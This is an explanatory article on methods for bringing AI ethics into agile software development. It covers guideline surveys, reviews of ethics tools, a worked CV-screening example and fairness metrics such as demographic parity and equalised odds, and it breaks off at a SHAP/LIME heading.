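# Methods for building AI ethics into agile software development

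## Agile development and the ethical decisions an AI project makes

Agile development is a way of building software in short cycles, in which the team revises the requirements as it works. Methods for building AI ethics into agile development are procedures, documents and tools that help a team take account of values like fairness, privacy and accountability while it builds an AI system. They include software that measures bias in a model, decks of question cards, and clauses in a team's working rules. Their designers have to connect very general statements of value to the small, concrete tasks that make up a team's weekly work.

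### How a requirement becomes working software

The Agile Manifesto of 2001 formalized the agile movement. Its principles put people, collaboration with customers and response to change above fixed processes and extensive documentation, as Zhang, Herda and colleagues recount in *AI and Agile Software Development* (2025). Agile teams are therefore less likely to adopt an ethics method that requires long paperwork. Most of the terms below come from Scrum, one of several agile frameworks. Ken Schwaber and Jeff Sutherland define it in *The Scrum Guide* (2020).

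A requirement usually begins as a user story, a single sentence of the form "As a [role], I want [goal], so that [reason]". The British company Connextra invented the format in 2001, and the Agile Alliance, in *User Story Template*, compares it to training wheels that teams often outgrow. The UK government requires the teams that build its online services to write user stories. In the example from its guidance, *Writing user stories* (2016), a UK resident wants to get onto the electoral register so that they can vote. Each story can include acceptance criteria, which are used to check whether the team has fulfilled it. For voter registration, one criterion is that the user knows how to register online and where to send a paper form.

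The story then goes into the backlog, the ordered list of work the team still has to do. The product owner decides what goes into the backlog and in what order. Schwaber and Sutherland say the product owner must be one person, not a committee, and that anyone who wants to change the backlog has to convince that person.

Suppose the registration story has reached the top of the backlog. The team works in sprints, cycles that usually last two to four weeks, and each sprint opens with a planning meeting. The product owner proposes how to make the product more valuable, and the developers choose items from the backlog and break them into tasks of a day or less. The developers decide how to build the feature. They meet for 15 minutes a day to check progress and adjust the plan.

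The registration feature must also meet the Definition of Done, the team's standing list of conditions for all finished work. *Quick tips*, from the US General Services Administration (GSA), gives examples of such conditions, including that automated tests have passed and that security scans show no critical vulnerabilities. The security condition is a non-functional requirement, which concerns how a system behaves, such as whether it is secure, fast or private, rather than what it does. Work that doesn't meet the Definition of Done goes back to the backlog, and the team may not release or present it.

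A sprint ends with two meetings. In the sprint review, the team shows the result to its main stakeholders and discusses with them what to do next. In the retrospective, the team examines how it worked and chooses improvements. The Scrum Guide allows a team to deliver finished work before either meeting and warns against treating the review as a gate to release. If a team leaves its ethical questions until the review, the software may already be in use.

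Griffiths (2026) notes in *What's New in the Agile Practice Guide* that many teams do not call their cycles sprints, and that teams now use generative AI in planning sessions.

### Eleven principles and what they leave open

Developers encounter ethics mostly as AI ethics principles, which are general values set out in guidelines for AI systems to respect. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, collected 84 guidelines from companies, governments, professional bodies and others, 88% of them released after 2016. They coded the contents and found eleven recurring principles.

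| Principle | Guidelines (of 84) | Some of the terms counted under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, interpretability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | non-discrimination, accessibility, redress |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | safety, security, prevention of harm |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |
| Beneficence | 41 | well-being, common good |
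| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

None of the eleven principles appears in every guideline, though the first five appear in more than half. A later review for the Council of Europe (2020) covered 116 documents and also found no principle common to all of them. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) reviewed 200 documents.

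Ethics guidelines often use the same term for different demands. Jobin and colleagues found that, under transparency, some guidelines call for disclosure of source code, and others for disclosure of how the system uses data, its limitations, or who is responsible for it. A developer cannot turn such varied demands into a task for the next sprint. Only three of the 84 documents specifically addressed developers or designers, while 27 addressed several groups and 24 addressed the issuer's own staff or members.

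### Does reading a code of ethics change decisions?

People who argue that developers need methods as well as guidelines often cite an experiment on the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. The ACM adopted its first code in 1972 and intends the current one, which covers computing in general rather than AI in particular, as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code serves that purpose.

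The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. All read that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the backbone was the ACM code, saw a short version of it and could open the full text. Everyone then responded to the same 11 vignettes, each a short description of a dilemma with two possible actions and an "unsure" option. The vignettes came from posts on a programmers' forum and an earlier study of business students, and covered matters such as how much user data to collect, honesty towards a customer, and whether to copy company data onto a private drive to work at home.

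The two groups showed no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 vignettes, whether the participants were students or professionals. The result held when the researchers excluded students who had barely looked at the code.

This result is less conclusive than its later use suggests. The comparison group had also read that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment measured what the code adds to a general appeal. The samples were small enough that a moderate effect could have gone undetected. On the vignette about user data, 29 of the 49 professionals who saw the code chose one particular action, against 26 of the 56 who did not, a gap of 13 percentage points that was not statistically significant. After a single reading, participants reported what they would do, and nobody observed them at work. McNamara and colleagues also report that in other fields, several studies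 of simulated decisions found fewer unethical choices where a code was present, while others found no effect.

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) nevertheless summarised the finding as showing that the effectiveness of codes is "almost zero". *ECCOLA* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2021) cites the experiment as evidence that guidelines rarely work in software engineering, then proposes its own method, a deck of cards with ethical questions for each sprint. It is safer to conclude only that showing developers a code once, without changing how they work, had no detectable effect on their stated choices. This is a fair reason to try another method, but it is not evidence that any particular alternative works.

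A side result suggests that knowing about a real case may affect ethical decisions. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars lowered emissions only when it detected an official inspection. Nineteen students recognised the story, and none of them said they would write such software. Students who did not mention it were more willing (p = .013). The comparison was not randomised, so those who recognised the scandal may have differed from the others in other ways too.

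Two other papers support the case for methods. Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues (2020), in *Ethics in the Software Development Process*, argue that a code's list of abstract values does not determine an action, so developers pick the values that suit them or fall back on gut feeling. Murali Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*, interviewed seven practitioners and surveyed 51, and concluded that ethical guidelines still do not reach day-to-day development. They used a convenience sample, and about half of the survey respondents worked in general software development rather than AI.

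### Decisions about the model and decisions about the project

A method has to help with some decision, and an AI project involves two quite different sorts. Technical decisions concern the data and the model: which records to train on, which variables to leave out, how to measure error and bias, how to explain an output. Technical tools, meaning software or procedures that a developer applies to data or a model, serve these. Project-level decisions concern the system as a whole:

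- whether to build it, whether something without AI would do, and when to stop or withdraw it
- for whom and for what use, and which uses to rule out
- who is affected besides the users, and whether those people get a say
- how much the system does by itself and where a person must step in
- what affected people learn about it and how they can object
- who answers for harm and pays for putting it right

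The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says everyone involved in an AI system shares responsibility for determining whether AI is an appropriate or necessary tool for the purpose. NIST's suggested actions include looking for alternatives without AI and writing down the system's task, purpose and minimum functionality. In 2021, Vakkuri and colleagues criticized tools for machine learning for not helping companies make decisions about the system and its future use, and said they knew of no method for these higher-level choices.

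Sound technical decisions cannot make up for a poor decision about the project itself. Chappidi and Singh (2026) point out in *To Build or Not to Build?* that fairness evaluations may miss problems that began when a team first formulated the task. For example, a team can equalise a model's error rates across groups without ever asking whether a model should make the prediction at all.

Gogoll and colleagues sort ethical decisions by the level at which they are made, using the example of a robot that cares for elderly people. Society decides through politics whether such robots are acceptable. A company decides whether to build one and on what business model, and a project team decides what the robot should be able to do. Finally, the development team chooses how to implement the features, for instance by designing the robot's video link so that it doesn't need to store images. The decision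 to build the robot has already been made by then, but Gogoll and colleagues argue that a developer who suspects that the people above have overlooked a serious issue has a duty to check.

The paper calls its scheme a stark simplification, and agile development does not fit it neatly. Agile teams often receive an open problem instead of a specification. In another of the paper's examples, a team is asked to keep birds off a property, and its members might suggest spikes, a falcon, high-pitched noise, or catching and relocating the birds. These options differ considerably in their ethics, and the choice among them determines what kind of system the team will build. In Scrum, the product owner is also part of the team. The team therefore makes some project-level decisions during the sprint, even when people above the team made the decision to build.

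### An invented example: screening CVs

In this invented example, a company sells recruitment software to employers, and a team of eight, including a product owner, maintains it in two-week sprints. Customers complain that popular vacancies attract hundreds of applications. Management promises them automatic CV screening, and the product owner adds a user story to the backlog: "As a recruiter, I want the software to rank incoming CVs, so that I can read the strongest applications first." The acceptance criteria are that a ranked list appears within ten seconds and that the recruiter can reorder it by hand. The Definition of Done requires passed tests and a clean security scan.

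Over the next few sprints somebody has to settle the matters below, deliberately or by default.

| Decision | Kind | Some of the options |
|---|---|---|
| Which past applications to train on | Technical | all customers' records, or only recent ones |
| What the model learns to predict | Technical | whom recruiters invited, or who later did well in the job |
| Which details of a CV the model may use | Technical | with or without postcode and career gaps |
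| How to measure fairness between groups | Technical | equal selection rates, or equal error rates |
| How to explain a score | Technical | a list of the main factors, or none |
| Whether to rank applicants at all | Project-level | a ranking, a simple filter set by the recruiter, or no new feature |
| Which employers and vacancies may use it | Project-level | all of them, or only those with very many applicants |
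| Whether the software may reject anyone | Project-level | automatic rejection, or ordering only |
| What applicants learn and can contest | Project-level | nothing, a notice, or a second look by a person |
| Who answers for a wrongly rejected applicant | Project-level | the vendor, the employer, or both |

The two kinds of decision are linked in several ways. Training a model to predict whom recruiters invited in the past is a choice about data, but it also means the product will repeat those recruiters' judgement, including their prejudices. The right measure of fairness depends on whether a low score delays an application or ends it. NIST recommends tracing such links. In its hiring example, a team should examine how changing what the model optimises alters the number of candidates who get an interview.

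The technical and ethical decisions differ more sharply in timing. The technical decisions will come up during the work because the developers cannot train a model without making them. The user story already settles whether to rank applicants, and nothing in the acceptance criteria or the Definition of Done will prompt the developers to consider automatic rejection, notice to applicants or liability. The Scrum Guide assumes that a product has known stakeholders and well-defined users or customers, which for this team are recruiters and the employers who pay. Applicants never use the software, appear in none of the story's three slots, and have not been invited to the sprint review. A developer who wants to raise their interests must therefore persuade the product owner to make room in the backlog or take the matter to the managers who promised the feature.

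## What reviews of AI ethics tools have counted

The recruitment team could start with existing aids. Universities, companies, governments and charities have published hundreds of them for putting AI ethics principles into practice, and since 2019 several groups of researchers have collected and sorted them. Their counts give some idea of where a development team can find help and where it will struggle. The reviewers use the word "tool" more loosely than developers do, and depending on the review it may mean a code library, a checklist, a workshop exercise or a research article.

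### How researchers make a review

Reviewers search databases for certain words, apply an inclusion rule to the results, and sort what remains into categories. Martins, Lana and Villela document each step in *Ethical Principles Application in the Development of AI Systems*. On 9 May 2024 they searched four academic libraries and a preprint server for work published since January 2019. A study had to contain "software development" or "algorithm development", a word beginning with "ethic", and either "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning".

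The search returned 3,442 studies, or 3,208 without duplicates. Martins and colleagues kept a study if it presented an approach that developers or designers could apply in practice when building an AI system, and dropped those that only compiled other people's work. They read titles and abstracts first, then introductions and conclusions, then whole texts, and ended with 102 studies. They did not assess the studies' quality because they wanted to map what exists.

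They then sorted the 102 studies by type of help, stage of development and ethical principle. Like several other reviewers, they used five broad principles instead of the eleven that Jobin and colleagues found in guidelines. The five are beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy (keeping people in control of decisions), justice, and explicability, which combines transparency with accountability. A study can count under several headings, so the counts add up to more than 102.

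### A grid of principles and stages

The stages come from Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019), in *From What to How*, the review that most later ones build on. They searched in February 2019 and followed new publications until mid-July. They screened over 1,000 results for material that was relevant, usable by machine-learning developers, and applicable across industries. They reviewed 425 sources in all. Ortega-Bolaños, Bernal-Salcedo and colleagues (2024), in *Applying the ethics of AI*, put the number of tools among them at 106.

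Morley and colleagues placed the tools in a 35-cell grid, with a row for each of the five principles and a column for each of seven stages of development. They took the stages from an auditing framework by the UK's data protection regulator. They filled in the row for non-maleficence to show how a developer might use the grid.

| Stage | What happens | Example under non-maleficence |
|---|---|---|
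| Business and use case | Someone defines a problem and proposes AI | Seven principles of "privacy by design" |
| Design | The business case becomes requirements for engineers | A step-by-step privacy impact assessment |
| Training and test data | The team obtains its data sets | Code that withholds data the program does not need |
| Building | The team builds the application | A tutorial on training models to resist hostile inputs |
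| Testing | The team tests the system | A way to verify that an autonomous agent never deliberately chooses what it believes to be unsafe |
| Deployment | The system goes live | Questions for policy and legal advocates about automated public services |
| Monitoring | The team assesses performance | A privacy audit procedure |

The row has an example for every stage, but some are code and others are lists of principles. The deployment example is meant for advocates, who are not part of a development team. Four of the seven examples concern privacy, though AI systems can also cause other kinds of harm.

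Explicability at the testing stage had the most tools in the grid, and most of these were statistical methods that explain a model's output after the fact. Almost all the tools for beneficence were for the two earliest stages, and the deployment column was nearly empty. Morley and colleagues took the lack of deployment tools as a sign that few tools help developers assess a system's effects on individuals, and even fewer its effects on society.

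Explicability's lead depends partly on the decision by Morley and colleagues to leave out the large literature on fairness in machine learning. They said this work mostly defines fairness and measures it statistically, whereas they wanted tools that prompt discussion of which design decision to make. They added that a decade of such work would not fit into one row of a table. If they had included it, their grid might have had a second crowded area under justice. They also excluded tools made for a single industry and had no access to companies' private tools.

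### The later counts

Ortega-Bolaños and colleagues searched more widely, using Google as well as academic databases. They searched between February and May 2023 for material published in English or Spanish from 2015 to 2022. They collected 352 resources and sorted them by stage and principle, relying mainly on each tool's own description. Their totals and those of Martins and colleagues are as follows.

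| Stage or principle | Ortega-Bolaños and colleagues (352 resources) | Martins and colleagues (102 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Business and use case | 101 (29%) | no figure in the discussion |
| Design | 113 (32%) | 99 (97%) |
| Data | 93 (26%) | 86 (84%) |
| Building or training | 89 (25%) | 20 (20%) |
| Testing | 159 (45%) | 17 (17%) |
| Deployment | 72 (20%), including monitoring | 12 (12%) |
| Monitoring | counted with deployment | 66 (65%) |
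| Justice | 167 (47%) | 61 (60%) |
| Non-maleficence | 159 (45%) | 47 (46%) |
| Explicability | 124 (35%) | 60 (59%) |
| Beneficence | 95 (27%) | 48 (47%) |
| Autonomy | 36 (10%) | 16 (16%) |

The count by Martins and colleagues is the better guide to the current state of the field because they searched later and kept only what a developer or designer could apply. By their figures, nearly every published approach supports design and most support work on data. Fewer support building, testing and deployment, but the number rises again for monitoring. They classed most of the studies as "notions", a category that covers frameworks, checklists, datasheets and metrics, or as procedures. There were 84 studies in the first category and 71 in the second, with 56 in both. Five studies dealt with audits or other assessments after development and one with education.

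These figures are a limited guide to where help is scarce, because one category includes 99 of the 102 studies. The monitoring figure may also overstate the field's coverage, because it counts a method that encourages teams to keep reflecting and to document their decisions alongside software that monitors a running system. Martins and colleagues list monitoring among the neglected late stages in one passage and describe growing interest in it in another. Their discussion of the stages omits business and use-case development, in which, under their scheme, teams define the problem and judge whether AI suits it.

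As of late 2026, the count is also two and a half years old. Martins and colleagues plan to extend it to publications from 2025. They mention two other reviews from that year, but neither replaces the count. De Paula Porto and colleagues reviewed techniques for eliciting and managing ethical requirements, which covers only the early part of a project. Batool, Zowghi and Bano reviewed AI governance and stressed that tools need to match particular roles and stages.

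### Why the totals disagree

The two reviews differ most on software. Martins and colleagues found no study that belonged in the category "code", while 162 of the 352 resources in the other review are code libraries or include one. A paper that presents a fairness library can easily omit the phrase "software development" and the word "ethics", and the search by Martins and colleagues would then have missed it. Classification also played a part. The examples Martins and colleagues give include fairness tests that run inside a model pipeline and monitors that detect when a live model's behaviour drifts, and one could reasonably call both of these code.

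This probably also explains why one review found more tools for testing than for any other stage, while the other ranked testing among the worst-supplied stages. Ortega-Bolaños and colleagues found that code libraries are prominent from data preparation to evaluation, and that 92 resources could help with explicability at the evaluation stage alone. A review that leaves out most of these libraries would find far fewer tools for testing.

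Behind such differences lie different ideas of what a tool is.

- Ortega-Bolaños and colleagues count any resource that can support ethical development, including laws, licences, books and case studies. Research articles form part of 217 of their 352 entries. They exclude code that its makers do not maintain well enough for others to use.
- Ayling and Chapman (2021), in *Putting AI ethics to work*, wanted something concrete that an organisation could apply. They collected 169 documents, threw out those that only stated or discussed principles, and had 39 left.
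- Crockett, Colyer and colleagues (2021), in *Building Trustworthy AI Solutions*, admit guidelines only if these describe methods or give instructions. They arrived at 77 toolkits.

The rise from 106 tools to 352 therefore doesn't measure how fast the field grew. Publication dates within a single review are a better measure. Ortega-Bolaños and colleagues found about twice as many resources from 2018 as from 2017.

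Despite their different definitions, the two later reviews both found fewer tools for autonomy than for any other principle, and fewer for deployment than for any other stage, even where the reviewers counted monitoring as part of deployment. Morley and colleagues had also found few tools for autonomy and almost none for deployment. The agreement carries some weight, but less than three independent findings would, because the later reviewers borrowed categories from the earlier ones.

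None of these counts directly measures how much help exists for project-level decisions, because they sort resources by development stage rather than by the decision they support. There are more resources for business and problem understanding (101) than for model training, but most of the material Ortega-Bolaños and colleagues found for the first two stages consists of frameworks, guidelines, reports and articles. A document can count towards the first stage by explaining why AI should benefit society, without giving a team any procedure for deciding whether to rank job applicants. Material on the early stages had already been published when Vakkuri and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of no method for higher-level decisions. Whether they were right depends on how much procedure a document must contain to count as a method.

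Only about one resource in ten in the larger review, and one study in six in the other, deals with autonomy. Morley and colleagues used that principle to cover human oversight and people's ability to make informed decisions about a system. For the recruitment team, this includes whether the software may reject an applicant without a recruiter looking at the application.

### Who takes part, and who checks the result

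Ayling and Chapman asked who is supposed to use each of the 39 tools they reviewed. They compared the tools with older practices such as environmental impact assessment, where the law often requires a developer to consult the public before building a dam or a road. They classed 16 tools as impact assessments, which predict effects in advance, and 16 as audits, which examine work already under way. The other seven were technical and design tools, including workshop materials.

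Developers, quality-assurance staff and the managers who deliver a product apply most of the tools, and senior management reads the results. Only two of the 39 tools involve users of the AI system in applying them, and only one involves the group that Ayling and Chapman call the "voiceless", which includes marginalised people and the natural environment. All 16 impact assessments rely on a checklist or questionnaire, but only five include a process for public or stakeholder participation, and only one calls for an expert committee.

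Outside checks are just as rare. Nearly all the tools are for self-assessment, and only five involve anyone outside the organisation. These include certified standards from the engineering association IEEE and public registers of algorithms or incidents. A team could complete most of the others without showing anyone the result. The comparison with environmental law is somewhat unfair to the toolmakers, as Ayling and Chapman acknowledge, because no AI-specific legislation required anyone to publish an assessment when they did their study. Their sample also ends in 2020, before the EU adopted its AI Act.

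Other studies have reached similar conclusions by reading toolkits closely. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022) examines 27 of them and finds a mismatch between the ethical work they describe and the support they give for it. *The ethico-politics of design toolkits*, which draws on earlier surveys, argues that most toolkits define ethics too narrowly to bring about much change.

### Tools tested in practice and tools for non-specialists

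The reviews contain little information on the two things a team choosing a tool would most like to know: whether it has worked for anyone else, and whether people without special training can use it.

| Review | Tested in practice | Usable by non-specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Morley and colleagues | no count; most tools give little help with practical use | no count; code libraries demand high skill |
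| Ayling and Chapman | no count | no count; system users help apply 2 of 39 |
| Crockett and colleagues | few examples of practical application | no toolkit met all criteria for small firms |
| Ortega-Bolaños and colleagues | no count; a maturity score instead | no count; proposed as future work |
| Martins and colleagues | no count; no quality assessment | no count |

Ortega-Bolaños and colleagues rate how developed each tool is, from "insufficient" to "advanced", based on its functionality, documentation, examples, updates and technical requirements. A well-maintained library can score highly on all of these without any evidence that it led a team to a better decision. They left some theoretical resources unrated because the criteria did not fit them. As a next step, they suggest classifying the tools by difficulty of use, which would require inspecting each one thoroughly.

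Crockett and colleagues, at Manchester Metropolitan University, come closest to answering the team's questions. They focused on firms with fewer than 250 employees and first asked them what obstacles they faced. Between July 2020 and June 2021 they held events including two round tables, with 20 and 18 participants from business, local government and national politics. The main obstacles were a lack of knowledge, skills and resources. Independent experts then judged the 77 toolkits against 33 criteria covering ethical principles, stages of the AI lifecycle, themes of responsible AI and practical usability.

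The experts found little guidance on how to apply the toolkits, and very few small firms used them. Since no single toolkit met every need, Crockett and colleagues ranked them in a table so that a firm can pick several. They advise small firms to start with tools for the stage when they conceive the system and expand from there. For the eight-person recruitment team, this would mean starting before the user story reaches the backlog.

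The advice is sensible, but it rests on the opinions of experts who read the toolkits. Morley and colleagues observed in 2019 that nobody can tell what effect such tools have until teams use them in real projects, and that without this evidence it is hard to make a business case for improving them. The later reviewers describe much the same situation, but with many more tools.

### The Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue

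In *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) collected solutions instead of counting publications. They looked for patterns, which in software engineering are reusable solutions to problems that keep coming up in a certain context. They searched 205 academic items and 69 items of "grey" literature, meaning material that companies, governments and other organisations publish outside academic journals. The search ran to the end of July 2022. They excluded work that only stated principles and work that dealt only with algorithms, because they wanted solutions that fall between the two.

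The catalogue divides its patterns into three groups, by where somebody has to act.

| Group | Patterns | What they concern | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 24 | rules and structures for an industry, an organisation or a team | certification, ethics committee, customised agile process |
| Process | 17 | steps in development, from requirements to operation | AI suitability assessment, ethical user story, ethical acceptance testing |
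| Product | 14 | features built into the system | a switch that turns the AI off, a "black box" that records decisions |

Each entry describes the context in which the pattern applies, the problem, the solution, benefits, drawbacks, related patterns and known uses. Including the drawbacks is valuable because people who propose a method rarely discuss its drawbacks at length. One drawback listed for ethics committees is that a committee may lack the expertise to judge a particular case. Those listed for ethical risk assessment are that organisations often carry it out only once and rely on subjective judgement.

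One entry, the AI suitability assessment, covers whether to use AI at all. The team examines the problem, the users' needs and the setting in which the system will work, then considers whether AI would make things better or worse. The entry notes that a design based on simple rules may be cheaper, more predictable and easier to understand. The assessment's drawback is the extra cost and effort. The recruitment team would use it to consider a filter set by the recruiter as an alternative to the ranking model. The paper describes the pattern in a single paragraph, which does not specify who should make the assessment, what questions to ask or what result should stop the project, and it names no organisation that has used the pattern.

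In their entry on the customised agile process, Lu and colleagues observe that agile methods concentrate on business value and largely neglect ethical principles. They suggest that teams extend their documents, roles, meetings, practices and culture to include these principles. The known uses they list are a Microsoft product that lets teams adapt their workflow, one company's own version of agile development, and a project-management tool. These show that firms can change an agile process, but none is an example of a firm doing so for ethical reasons.

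Lu and colleagues also list 40 tools from Microsoft, Google, IBM, Meta and Amazon, the five large companies that had published the most. Most of these tools address privacy, security, reliability, safety, fairness or explanation at the level of the model. The researchers call for more work on accountability, people's ability to contest a decision, and human values, especially at the level of the whole system. When they published, they had not yet tested whether their own catalogue was useful in industrial projects.

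## Technical tools for machine learning and the decisions they leave open

The company tools that Lu and colleagues listed mostly work on the model. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of practitioners and also found that existing tools concentrate on a model's outputs, with much less support for earlier work such as formulating the problem or labelling the data. Technical tools do suit agile development in that developers can add many of them to the automated tests their team already runs.

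| Kind of tool | What the team supplies | What happens | What comes out | Place in a sprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness toolkit (Fairlearn, AI Fairness 360) | correct answers, the model's decisions, each person's group | code compares rates between groups | a number for each metric | a test that can block a release |
| Explanation method (SHAP, LIME) | a model and one case | code estimates how much each input moved the score | a bar chart or list of factors | debugging, or a feature of the product |
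| Model card or datasheet | facts about a model or a data set | people fill in a template | a short document | an update with each new version |
| Evaluation suite for language models | prompts and a scoring rule | code runs the prompts and scores the answers | pass rates by topic | a test after each change of model or instructions |

### Fairness toolkits

Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, and AI Fairness 360, which began at IBM, are free code libraries. In Fairlearn, a developer passes three lists of equal length to a function: the correct answers, the model's decisions and each person's group. The function returns a single number, such as the lowest group selection rate divided by the highest. According to *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), AI Fairness 360 reports similar metrics as the first of three stages. It also offers algorithms for reducing the bias it detects. Some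 change the training data, some change the training process, and others change the finished model's decisions.

Suppose the recruitment team tests its ranking model on 200 past applications that it kept out of the training data. Recruiters have already judged which applicants were qualified. The model "selects" an applicant by ranking them high enough for a recruiter to read their CV. The following results are invented.

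| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 50 | 30 |
| Qualified and selected | 40 | 24 |
| Unqualified and selected | 10 | 14 |

To turn this into a release test, a developer writes a few lines of code that recompute a metric whenever the model changes and stop the release if the value crosses a limit. The team first has to choose the metric and the limit. It also has to know who belongs to which group, which can be difficult. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a report for the nonprofit World Privacy Forum, points out that measuring disparities requires attributes such as race or age, whose use data protection rules may restrict.

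### Three definitions of fairness applied to one model

Let Ŷ = 1 if the software selects an applicant, Y = 1 if the applicant is qualified, and G be the applicant's group. Then P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) is the share of group A that the software selects. Three common fairness metrics each require a different rate to be equal in both groups.

- Demographic parity requires equal selection rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B).
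- Equalised odds requires P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B) for both y = 1 and y = 0. Qualified applicants must have the same chance of selection in both groups (the true positive rate), and so must unqualified applicants (the false positive rate).
- Predictive parity requires equal precision, the share of selected applicants who are qualified: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B).

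| Rate | Group A | Group B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50/100 = 50% | 38/100 = 38% | fails demographic parity (ratio 0.76) |
| True positive rate | 40/50 = 80% | 24/30 = 80% | equal |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 14/70 = 20% | equal, so the model satisfies equalised odds |
| Precision | 40/50 = 80% | 24/38 = 63% | fails predictive parity |

The same model therefore passes or fails depending on which metric the developer chose for the test. There are reasons to use each one. Equalised odds gives qualified people the same chance of being selected in either group. Demographic parity shows that group B gets fewer interviews overall. Precision matters to recruiters, who will find that 14 of the 38 people selected from group B are unqualified, compared with 10 of the 50 from group A, and may start to discount everyone from group B.

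The team can satisfy a different metric by moving the cut-off for group B, if the law where it operates allows separate cut-offs. The next table leaves the cut-off for group A unchanged and again uses invented figures for the two new cut-offs for group B.

| Cut-off for group B | Selected | Of these, qualified | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision | Metric satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
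| Unchanged | 38 | 24 | 80% | 20% | 63% | equalised odds |
| Lower | 50 | 27 | 90% | 33% | 54% | demographic parity |
| Higher | 20 | 16 | 53% | 6% | 80% | predictive parity |

The higher cut-off gives recruiters equally reliable lists but turns away 14 of the 30 qualified people in group B. The lower one turns away only three of them, but recruiters read 23 unsuitable CVs. Both effects can be calculated, but choosing the metric also requires a value judgement about how many hours of wasted reading are acceptable to avoid missing one qualified applicant.

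Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* suggests that demographic parity may be appropriate if the data are known to contain biases, and that equalised odds may be useful if the historical record is sound and both kinds of error matter about equally. The software cannot check these conditions, so the team has to investigate them. Suppose past recruiters in the example wrongly judged 20 qualified people in group B to be unqualified, and the model selected four of those 20. Group B then actually had 50 qualified applicants, of whom the model selected 28, so the true positive rate was 56% instead of 80%. The model would still pass the equalised-odds test, because the test uses the recruiters' judgements as the correct answers.

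Choosing a limit is no easier than choosing a metric. Many tools use 0.8 as the lowest acceptable ratio of selection rates, following the four-fifths rule in the 1978 US guidelines on employee selection. The recruitment model, at 0.76, would fail. In US hiring, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, though not as proof of illegal discrimination. According to Fairlearn, the rule "has no validity" outside US federal employment law. Even if the model's underlying selection rates were equal, a gap of at least 12 percentage points would arise by chance in roughly 9% of samples with 100 applicants in each group.

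The result can change again with the level at which the team measures. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a larger share of male than female applicants to graduate study. But only four of its 85 departments showed bias against women, and six showed bias against men. The overall gap arose because women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. The recruitment team would have to decide whether to compare groups across all vacancies, within each employer, or within each vacancy, where there may be too few applicants to draw any conclusion.

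### Why the metrics conflict

The best-known dispute over fairness metrics concerned COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica correctly reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The vendor, Northpointe, replied, also correctly, that its ratings satisfied predictive parity, meaning that about the same share of people rated high-risk in each group went on to reoffend.

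Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with one equation. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that truly has the property in question (here, being qualified). FPR is the false positive rate, FNR the share of qualified people the model misses, and PPV the precision. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the recruitment example, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 for group A and 0.43 × 0.58 × 0.8 = 0.2 for group B. Because the base rates are 50% and 30%, the error rates can match only if precision differs. If the team raised precision in group B to 80% and still missed a fifth of the qualified applicants, the false positive rate there would fall to 8.6%, and equalised odds would no longer hold. In the COMPAS data that Chouldechova analysed, covering 6,150 defendants in one Florida county, the base rates were 51% for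 Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

Predictive parity and equal error rates are therefore incompatible unless the base rates are equal or, as *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) adds, the model makes no false positive errors. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. They set three conditions. First, scores must be accurate within each group, so that about 70% of the people scored at 70% in each group are qualified. Second, qualified people must receive the same average score in both groups. Third, unqualified people must also receive the same average score in both groups. A method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction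 or nearly equal base rates.

Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds when groups have different base rates. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its base rate, TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. Equalised odds requires both groups to have the same TPR and FPR. If their base rates differ, their selection rates can then be equal only when TPR equals FPR, so that being qualified makes no difference to an applicant's chances. *Group Fairness Metrics* notes that even a perfect classifier fails demographic parity when base rates differ. In the recruitment example, it would select 50 people from group A and 30 from group B, a ratio of 0.6, which is lower than the flawed model's 0.76.

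The theorems show that no method can satisfy every definition of fairness at once when groups differ and prediction is imperfect, as is usual in hiring. They don't show that fairness is impossible or that all choices are equally good. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend which condition to give up. They also point out that the result holds however the scores are produced, so a company would not avoid it by going back to human recruiters.

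### SHAP and LIME

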